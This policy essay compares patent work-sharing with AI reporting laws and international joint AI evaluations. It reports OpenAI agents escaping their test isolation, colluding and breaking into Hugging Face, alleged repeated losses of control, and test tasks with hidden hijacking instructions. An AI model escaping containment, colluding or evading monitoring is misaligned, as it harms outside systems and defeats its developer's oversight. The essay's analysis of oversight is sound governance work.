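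These figures do not prove that every office did a full search of its own. An examiner may read the shared report, accept that it is accurate and still prefer another document that would block the patent just as well. Applicants also amend their claims, so examiners in different countries may be judging somewhat different versions. Wada's data leave out journal articles and other non-patent literature, and about half the inventions came from Japan. Different citations also do not necessarily mean different outcomes, which a separate group of studies examines.

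A later study, *When do the USPTO examiners cite as the EPO examiners?* (Wada 2020), found clearer signs of reuse. Of 274,100 earlier patents that US examiners had cited in rejections, the EPO had cited only about 20 percent against the same invention. But with other factors held constant, a US citation was 4.6 percentage points more likely to match a European one if the US examiner acted after the European search report came out. A match was about 22 points more likely if the document was in the international search report, though this figure overstates the effect because the EPO often writes that report itself, in which case a document in it matches almost by definition.

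US examiners therefore seem to use the European search when they have it. Wada warns that this is not necessarily good. An examiner who has a colleague's list may use the time saved to look for something new, or may stop looking. If examiners stop looking, citations would converge, but the combined search would be less thorough.

When another authority has done the international search, the EPO usually adds a supplementary search of its own. The EPO wrote 31 percent of the international search reports in 2025, and it would normally supplement the other 69 percent if the applicants sought a European patent. Wada notes that these extra searches add few new citations for applications from the United States.

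Some repetition is useful, however, because searchers miss things. In *Obstacles to prior art searching by the trilateral patent offices*, Wada (2016) took 97,828 inventions that went through the PCT to all three offices, collected every earlier patent that any of the offices eventually cited, and checked which of these the international search had already found. European searchers were more likely to find European patents than Japanese ones, and searches for Japanese applications strongly favored Japanese patents. Complex applications were harder to search, while older and frequently cited patents were easier to find. Later amendments explain some of the misses, since searchers cannot anticipate every change to a claim, but Wada concludes that a second search duplicates the first only where both offices can find the same prior art.

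Patent offices have tried to get the benefits of several searches in one report. WIPO's *Collaborative Search and Examination Pilot Project* (2013) traces the idea to a 2010 recommendation for trials in which examiners with complementary skills would write a report together. In a later pilot, an examiner at one of the world's five largest patent offices drafted the report and colleagues at the other four suggested additions. WIPO reports that the five offices completed 468 reports this way. The offices had still not decided what to charge for the reports, and WIPO expected most of the applications to have no final national decision by June 2022. Using five examiners on one report is worthwhile only if it prevents a good deal of later work.

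Thomas is therefore right that the treaty has not replaced much national work, at least as far as these studies can show. But "failed" is too strong for the search itself, because examiners in other countries use the information it provides. Measuring examiners' time would settle the question, but none of Wada's studies does so.

### The Patent Prosecution Highway

Some patent offices have added a stronger incentive to share work. Under the Patent Prosecution Highway, an applicant whose claims have been assessed favorably at one office can ask another office to examine matching claims ahead of its normal queue. The earlier assessment can be a national office's decision to allow the claims or, in the PCT version, a favorable written opinion or preliminary examination report. Most of the PCT arrangements are between two offices, but a larger group of offices shares a single set of rules. The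 second office can use the first office's work but still decides under its own law.

WIPO states that the Highway speeds up processing and reduces examiners' workload. Mondaq's *Recent USPTO Changes and Global Strategies for Patents* recommends it as a quick and cost-effective way to get a patent allowed. Both claims are plausible, but only applicants with a favorable result can join, and their applications would probably have gone more smoothly anyway. A fair test would compare similar applications inside and outside the program.

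Few applicants use the PCT version. Offices received 9,141 requests in 2025, equal to about 1.4 percent of the previous year's national entries, though the data omit some offices, including Germany's. The United States received 3,833 of the requests, and the EPO had done the earlier work in 3,370 of them.

In at least 1,846 cases, about a fifth of the total, the office that received the request had also done the earlier work, so it was not relying on another country. The Japanese office, for instance, received 1,643 requests, and 946 of them rested on its own international reports. An office can most easily trust the work of its own colleagues, so these cases are little evidence of whether it would trust a foreign office.

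### What to expect from shared AI evaluations

What follows is inferred from patents, since no one has tested these lessons on AI. The first inference is that a common evaluation could be widely used and still save governments very little work. Developers might file tens of reports a year in the agreed format while every national institute still ran its own tests. Unlike the PCT's statistics, the records kept by members of an AI agreement would need to show which tests each government skipped because another had already run them, and how much staff time that saved.

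Reliance on shared results would also matter more for AI than it does for patents. The PCT has survived even though national offices rely only weakly on its search reports, because applicants value the delay. AI developers generally want to release models sooner, and a first report in month 16 would often arrive after the developer had replaced the model. The common procedure would have to save developers time by replacing five rounds of tests with one. If all five governments then repeated the tests, developers would face six rounds and would have good reason to lobby against the agreement.

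Developers would still gain from a slow evaluation if the rules let them sell a model while it was being evaluated, much as inventors gain from a long "patent pending" period. The public would bear the risk in the meantime. An agreement should therefore state what a developer may do with a model before the common report is ready, even if each government may set a stricter rule.

The citation studies suggest that evaluators in different countries would find different problems in the same model. In patent law this often does no harm, since one good reason is enough to reject a claim, whichever office finds it. But if an AI institute finds that a model helps with cyberattacks and misses that it also helps with biological weapons, the developer may fix the first problem and release the model with the second.

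Governments should therefore avoid duplicating tests without discouraging one another from running different ones. An institute with unusual expertise, such as in a particular language or in power grids, could add tests that the shared evaluation lacks. For the most serious risks, it could finish its own work before reading the first institute's results, which would reduce the temptation to stop looking. Patent applicants requested only 35 supplementary searches from the whole PCT system, which suggests that developers are unlikely to ask for additional tests themselves, so governments would have to arrange and pay for them.

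A direct copy of the Patent Prosecution Highway would be risky because it speeds up only favorable results. A developer whose model had passed in one country would get faster treatment in the next, and so would look for the most lenient country to start in. Patent applicants have some reason to do the opposite. Wada describes US and Japanese applicants choosing the EPO because its searches have a better reputation, even though they cost more. An inventor may prefer to learn early about a document that would defeat the application. Developers would choose a strict institute for similar reasons only if other governments gave more weight to its results. Unfavorable results need the faster route in any case, since a government about to accept a model should hear quickly that another institute has found something dangerous.

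The US pilot suggests a modest way to give a shared report more influence without making it binding. Governments could require developers to respond to the report's findings before governments decide on the model. A developer could answer that a finding was wrong or that a new safeguard had dealt with it. The rule would leave open how much risk is acceptable. The pilot's results should give some idea of whether such a requirement changes what applicants do.

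If governments don't trust one another's tests, Thomas's alternative to the PCT offers a simpler arrangement. Patent offices would run a system in which a filing with one counted as a direct national filing in the others, with no international search. Thomas argues that sharing work made sense when individual offices had limited capacity, but matters less now that AI can automate much of an examination. For AI safety, a developer would send one report to one government, which would pass it to the rest, and each would run whatever tests it wanted. This would reduce paperwork but not testing, so it would suit tests that are easy to repeat much better than those that depend on a few experts or on special access to the model.

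## Agreeing what developers report, to whom and when

A developer can send one report to many governments only if those governments agree on what belongs in it. The European Union, three American states, South Korea and China already require AI developers to report something. The three state laws share most of their wording although no treaty links them, which shows how far reporting rules can converge. But governments that agree on a form can still miss an important event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and California said the incident fell below its new law's reporting threshold.

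### The rules already in place

In the EU, a developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The AI Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter but Meta has not, according to METR's comparison of the laws. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes EU guidelines under which a developer outside the Code must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act and may receive more requests for information, which gives developers a practical reason to sign the Code.

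California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, has two levels of duty. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York and Illinois use the same two levels.

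South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above a compute threshold to manage risks throughout a model's life and to submit the results to a ministry. China has no close equivalent. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. A company may therefore have to file for a small chatbot with a large audience but not for a far more capable model that it uses only internally.

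| Rules | Who must report | Main documents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, though the European AI Office can exempt or add models | Safety framework; model report before release in the EU | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Public framework; public transparency report; internal-use summaries | In force since 1 January 2026 |
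| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Developers above 10^26 operations | Results of risk management | In force since January 2026 |
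| China's generative AI measures | Public services able to influence opinion | Security assessment; algorithm filing | In force since August 2023 |

| Rules | Recipient of incident notices | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
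| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Same as New York | Same as New York |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | None fixed in the Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China | Cyberspace and other authorities, under general cybersecurity rules | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Depends on the law breached |

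In the states, developers send the 24-hour notice to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, even if that is not the office that receives ordinary reports.

Four of the six sets of rules use 10^26 operations, so a common threshold for coverage could start there and leave the EU free to cover smaller models. Penalties differ far more. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum is $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. Governments could keep these differences under a procedural agreement, but a developer short of time would have good reason to finish the EU paperwork first.

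### A safety plan of the developer's own choosing

The American laws are mostly procedural even within one state. SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. Another topic is the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could cause a catastrophe, which the developer picks itself. The state can penalize a developer for not following its own framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

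Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, while another promises only to review such a model carefully. If both then release one, only the first has broken the law, although the danger is the same. A rule that holds developers to their own promises can therefore discourage firm ones. Developers are also allowed to weaken an existing promise if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The main pressure to make firm promises and not weaken them is publicity, since competitors, customers and legislators can read the frameworks.

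Illinois added an independent audit, in which the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency reports. METR points out that the law does not direct the auditor to assess whether a model is safe.

The EU's Code goes further by requiring a developer to explain to the regulator, the AI Office, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, though the developer still proposes the standard. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out.

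### How New York's law came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed a different bill in 2025. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill required annual safety reviews and incident notices within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

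Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the main article with text that closely follows California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and dropped the ban on deployment.

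That ban was the closest any of the state laws came to limiting acceptable risk. New York and California therefore converged on procedure partly because New York dropped a substantive rule. Hochul's complaint about vagueness fits the phrase "unreasonable risk", but legislators could have made it more precise instead of deleting it. Countries that align their reporting laws could lose stricter national rules in the same way, unless the agreement expressly protects those rules.

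Lawyers disagree about how similar the two states' laws now are. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls some other provisions a marked departure. Overall, Wiley's description fits the statutes better. Even the required frameworks differ slightly, though a single detailed document would satisfy both states. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

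Other differences would be harder to resolve with a common form. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 12 days shorter than California's. Its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and large developers must share the cost of running it. The states also differ on who else may receive the reports. California may forward incident reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. New York's office may, at its discretion, send them to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include a foreign regulator. An international agreement would need New York's wording, because a common form is of little use to foreign regulators if the office that receives it cannot send it to them.

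On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair, because the definitions match almost word for word, but from January 2027 a developer that has a serious incident may have to notify one office in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and one in Brussels, under three different timetables.

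Each state law already contains a possible remedy, a clause that lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. A developer can then comply with the state's rules by following the federal ones, and a breach of the federal rules counts as a breach of the state's. An international agreement could use the same clause with the common report in place of the federal law. Each government would then keep its own statute but accept the shared report. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits, and if every country added a condition like this, no common report would qualify.

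### A questionnaire and a dossier

The closest thing to an international AI report is voluntary. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for it in February 2025. The questions cover seven areas:

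- how an organization identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages risks and protects information;
- what it publishes about its systems;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it labels AI-generated content;
- what safety research it funds;
- how it serves wider human interests.

Twenty organizations filed in the first round, which the OECD published that April. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school. The questions mostly call for written descriptions of an organization's practices, not results for a particular model, so a reader can learn that two companies both test for dangerous capabilities but cannot compare their results. Comparison is also harder because a school that uses AI and a company that trains frontier models have little in common to report.

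The framework shows that competing companies will answer the same questions in public, but a mandatory version would need to cover a narrower group, require a separate report for each model, and replace most of the essays with fixed fields.

Drug regulators have a form much closer to what AI would need. The United States, the EU and Japan agreed in 2000 on the Common Technical Document, which sets out how a company organizes an application to sell a medicine. The first of its five modules contains national forms and proposed labels, and differs from country to country. The other four are shared and cover summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials.

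Regulators still decide separately. In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although its two main trials had given conflicting results. That December the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended refusal, and Japanese advisers wanted more data. The companies had organized the evidence in much the same way for all three, so the regulators' disagreement was about what it proved.

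The drug dossier works partly because regulators agreed on much more than its headings. The dossier format does not specify which studies a company must do, but separate international guidelines cover matters such as how to run a clinical trial and test for toxicity. Without similar guidelines for AI evaluations, developers could report incomparable results under identical headings. Drug reviews also take many months, longer than some frontier models stay at the frontier, so an AI report would have to be much shorter.

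### The fields of a common report

The design below combines parts of the existing laws with the separate national module that drug regulators use. No government has adopted the proposed rules.

| Field | Main choice | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Product name, or a digital fingerprint of the exact version | Both, because developers update models under the same name |
| Coverage | Exact training compute, or a range | Range in public, exact figure to governments |
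| Stage of use | File at public release, or when extensive internal use begins | An initial report at internal use and an update before release |
| Developer's thresholds | Developer's own wording, or a common vocabulary | Own wording, with the nearest common term beside it |
| Risks assessed | Only risks in the developer's framework, or a fixed list | Fixed list, with "not assessed" as a permitted answer that needs a reason |
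| Test results | Summary, or full record | Summary in public, full record to governments |
| Safeguards | General description, or evidence that they work | Evidence, including known ways around them, in confidence |
| Outside evaluators | Whether any took part, or what they could see | Names, length and type of access, and the developer's power to edit findings |
| Changes | A complete new report, or a list of differences | List of differences, with a complete report once a year |
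| Redactions | Silent removal, or marked gaps | Marked gaps with a reason |
| National annex | Unlimited extra questions, or none | Extra questions allowed, but published and explained |

The list of risks that reports must cover may be the most important thing to agree on. The state laws require a large developer to summarize the risk assessments it made under its own framework. If the framework leaves out a risk, the developer has nothing to summarize, and readers may not notice the gap. A developer may also omit an assessment it promised. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and did not. With a fixed list, anyone could spot such an omission without first studying the company's promises. The list would not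 oblige developers to treat any risk as serious, so countries that disagree about whether persuasion or job losses are serious risks could still use the same one.

Timing is the next most important choice. The state laws let a developer publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, which leaves no time to act on the report before release. The EU's Code requires the report before the model goes on the market. A common rule could require filing before release and let each country decide how far in advance. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access to a model, which would be a reasonable starting point for negotiation.

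Illinois requires developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, a useful rule that other governments could easily copy. It would let a small regulator compare fifty reports without a large staff. But this works only if the reports use the same fields, since software cannot make results from different tests comparable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident notice, unlike a model report, is meant to warn people quickly, so it should go out before anyone has a full account of what happened.

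In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California, the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law.

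The law's definition explains why. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
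3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

There were no reports of deaths or injuries, or of damage on anything like that scale, so only the fourth type could plausibly apply. The agents got around their isolation, but the law requires deception of the developer, and escaping a test environment is not necessarily deceptive. The law also excludes tests designed to elicit the behavior. OpenAI could argue that it was testing for hacking, while a regulator could answer that the test was not designed to elicit deception or attacks on outsiders. Someone would also have to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a developer could in good faith conclude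 that it did not.

In the timeline below, day 0 is the day on which OpenAI had good reason to believe that its agents had broken in.

| Deadline | Rule | Would it have applied in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | State laws: imminent danger of death or serious injury | No. Only California's law was in force, and there was no sign of such danger |
| Day 2 | EU Code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not, since the target was a platform for software developers |
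| Day 3 | New York and Illinois: any critical safety incident | No. Neither law was in force, and both have California's definition |
| Day 5 | EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, if the Act covered the models involved |
| Day 15 | California: any critical safety incident | No, according to the state |
| Every 4 weeks until resolved | EU Code: progress reports | Only if the day 5 rule applied |
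| 60 days after resolution | EU Code: final report with root causes | Only if the day 5 rule applied |

The EU's rules fit best, but it is uncertain whether they applied. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting if the agents ran on an unreleased model than on one it already sold in Europe. The AI Office also could not enforce these duties until 2 August. If the rules applied and OpenAI resolved the incident on day 30, it would have owed a first notice by day 5, a progress report within four weeks and a final report by day 90.

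China's general cybersecurity rules have much shorter deadlines, but they mainly apply to the operator of the affected network. If the target had been a Chinese platform, its operator might have had to report the attack within hours. The operator could have described the damage but not why the agents had attacked.

New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference to the outcome, because its definition is the same as California's.

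California later sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents, under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also accuses the company of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. Much about the break-in did become public without a legal duty to report it. But the state says it had to use subpoenas to ask about the rest, and received mostly public material and redacted documents.

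OpenAI has since said that California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have accepted an earlier and broader bill.

A better definition would cover incidents whether or not anyone was injured. For example, it could include any event in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set and either reaches a system the developer does not control or disables the developer's monitoring. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify. But if the definition included every failure of control inside a laboratory, the 80 incidents alleged in California would have produced 80 urgent notices from one company, and officials might have overlooked the important ones. Developers could instead record contained failures in a log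 and file it every three months with their summaries of internal risk.

### One strict deadline or several

A single deadline is easy to understand and hard to evade. A developer with 72 hours to report any incident does not have to decide first whether it was a cybersecurity breach, an infrastructure failure or a threat to life. This helps because people usually know least about an incident at the beginning. But early notices may be incomplete or wrong, and a developer may have its best engineers writing a report when they should be stopping an attack.

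Tiers give the most urgent events priority, but someone must classify an event before its deadline is clear. Oddly, the EU's tiers give a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure but ten to report a death, perhaps because it takes longer to establish that a model caused a death. In the state laws, the faster tier depends on whether people are still in danger, which is a better test of urgency than the kind of harm already done.

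When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A company that spends a month deciding whether an event meets the definition could argue that it discovered the incident only at the end of that month. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

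The best common rule would have a single strict deadline for the first notice and put the detail in later ones:

- Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, the developer would file a short notice with the date, the model, what happened and whether it is still happening.
- If people were in danger, or the model still had access to someone else's systems, it would have 24 hours.
- By day 15 it would classify the incident and correct any errors in the first notice.
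- It would then follow the EU's schedule of progress reports every four weeks and a final report on causes within 60 days of resolution.

The state laws allow but do not require a developer to amend its first notice, so a regulator may never receive the explanation. Under the combined rule, governments would have heard about the Hugging Face break-in by day 3 and received a classified account by day 15, even if OpenAI was still investigating.

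### What the public sees

The three states make frameworks and transparency reports public but keep incident notices confidential. Developers may redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The EU's Code requires less public disclosure. Developers send full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce risk.

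Publishing reports lets outsiders check them at no cost to regulators. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its documents because both were public. In a confidential system, only the office receiving the reports could have noticed the omission, and it might have lacked the staff or the will to pursue it. Publication also lets countries outside the agreement learn about models their citizens use.

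For incidents, the case for confidentiality is stronger. An early notice may describe an unfixed security hole, and a company that expects bad headlines may write as little as the law allows. The states try to compensate for the secrecy with annual reports that combine and anonymize the incidents. But only a few companies train frontier models, so anonymity will be difficult. If a report said that an unnamed developer's agents had broken into a large model-sharing platform, readers would know which developer it was. To hide the company's identity, officials would have to leave out most of what makes the incident worth studying.

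Governments could publish the basic facts of an incident before its technical details. Within 30 days, say, the office receiving the report would publish the developer's name, the date, the type of incident and whether the danger had passed. It would keep the technical account confidential until the developer and any victims had repaired the weakness. Publishing these facts would make developers somewhat less candid, but they already face penalties for failing to report, and they have less to fear from the release of four facts specified in advance than from a leak.

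Other governments need more information than the public does, and need it sooner. Matching incident classes, which the Paris Declaration's signatories favor, would not give an official in Tokyo the right to read a notice filed in Sacramento. An agreement would have to require the office that first receives a notice to forward it, perhaps within a day, and require every recipient to protect it at least as well as that office does. Every member could receive the basic facts, while working attack methods would go only to those who need them to protect their own systems. California and Illinois would have to amend their lists of permitted recipients or rely on the federal government to pass the notices on.

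## Running evaluations that other governments can use

A government that receives another country's test result has to decide whether to believe it or run the test again. Since 2024, nine countries and the European Union have worked together to make AI test results comparable. They have published three joint tests and a guide to good practice, but no rule requires members to accept each other's results. Governments do have such rules for chemical safety and computer security, where they rely on common test methods and outside checks of the laboratories.

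### The Network

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

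The Network's new name drops the word "safety", and its members now concentrate on how to measure what models can do. This focus suits procedural harmonization, but the Network cannot compel developers to hand over their models, and China is not a member.

### Three joint tests

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan for languages, UK for cybersecurity | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, UK for cybersecurity |
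| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each half |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | Public tests of mathematics, reading and multilingual ability | Up to 699 prompts per language; 40 hacking tasks and 13,000 other cybersecurity prompts | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |

In the pilot, three institutes tested one model on the same grade-school mathematics problems and got scores from 89.9 to 96.4 percent. All three had first shown the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean institutes had used the same eight. After exchanging code and transcripts, they traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that extracted its final answer. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2, close to the American 96.4 and the British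 94.8 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

A reading test produced a wider gap that debugging could not close. The British institute scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the American institute at 82.7. The American institute had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time tailoring its instructions. Neither approach was a mistake, but the British score shows how the model performs with simple instructions, while the American score shows how well it can do with this extra help.

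The language tests of February 2025 checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. Native speakers judged 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's, according to *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Both models were slightly safer in English than in most other languages. They were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules.

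A third model graded every response so that the institutes could see whether AI could replace the human judges. It disagreed with the judges on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin and between 6 and 9 percent in Farsi, French and Korean. They often disagreed when a response began with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The model being tested suggested getting legal advice but also explained what kind of sample would work. The AI grader accepted the response because of the warning, while the human judge rejected it.

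Human judges assessed responses in their own national context. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer tested anything harmful. One prompt concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016. A common test of whether a model helps people break the law therefore needs to specify which country's law applies.

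The February cybersecurity tests went more smoothly than the pilot because the institutes agreed on prompts in advance and used the same software, the UK's Inspect. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time reconciling results.

### What changed when the institutes tested agents

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. In July 2025 the institutes gave two agents tasks that involved fraud or sensitive information. Some of the tasks were openly malicious, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

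The agents did much worse than the models in the earlier conversations. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed about 46 percent of its tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent across languages. The other averaged about 23 percent, ranging from 14 to 35 percent. The best result for any subset of tasks was between 60 and 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent in the February conversations.

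Part of this gap comes from the scoring. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing to help or being unable to work the tools, as well as by doing something dangerous. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of these tasks. The models and topics had also changed since February, and each figure comes from a single run. The results support the institutes' cautious view that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, but they do not measure how much harder.

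AI graders also became less reliable. One disagreed with the human judges on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and on about 23 percent on average, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute. The other disagreed on 23 to 41 percent, with an average of about 28 percent. The graders were usually too lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the human judges marked it as a failure, while some AI graders passed it because the agent had not finished. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

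In the cybersecurity half, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia changed one setting at a time to see what affected the score. Removing a tool, rewording the instructions, or doubling an agent's text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) made little difference. Later models may behave differently, since the Network's guidance now cites British evidence that larger token budgets raise success rates on hacking tasks. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, hurt one agent and barely affected the other. The full report and the summary differ on which agent was hurt, although the full report's data clearly point to the one it calls Model E. Because two accounts of the same experiment can differ in this way, governments should exchange the underlying records as well as the summaries.

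### Who ran the models

The Network's members did not share the work equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded what each institute did in each exercise and found that the institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is wealthy, so money alone does not explain the division, and the documents do not show whether either institute wanted a larger role.

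A country that has never run a test is poorly placed to decide whether to rely on someone else's. It may also be the first to notice a flaw. When the AI graders did badly in Kiswahili, Kenya's staff could see the errors but did not control the grading tools. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work.

Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part. The three exercises were experiments on testing methods and were not meant to determine whether a model was safe to release. The models they used are far behind today's frontier.

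### What the members agree on

In February 2026, Britain's institute published a list of eight points on which the members agreed, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Evaluators should state the purpose of a test before they design or run it.
- They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly.
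- They should check quality, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should include estimates of uncertainty and come from realistic conditions.
- Tests should consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of these, but the members left five more contentious questions open. They had not decided whether every test should start from a "risk model" (an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm), what evaluators should do first when money and staff are limited, how much information to share, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

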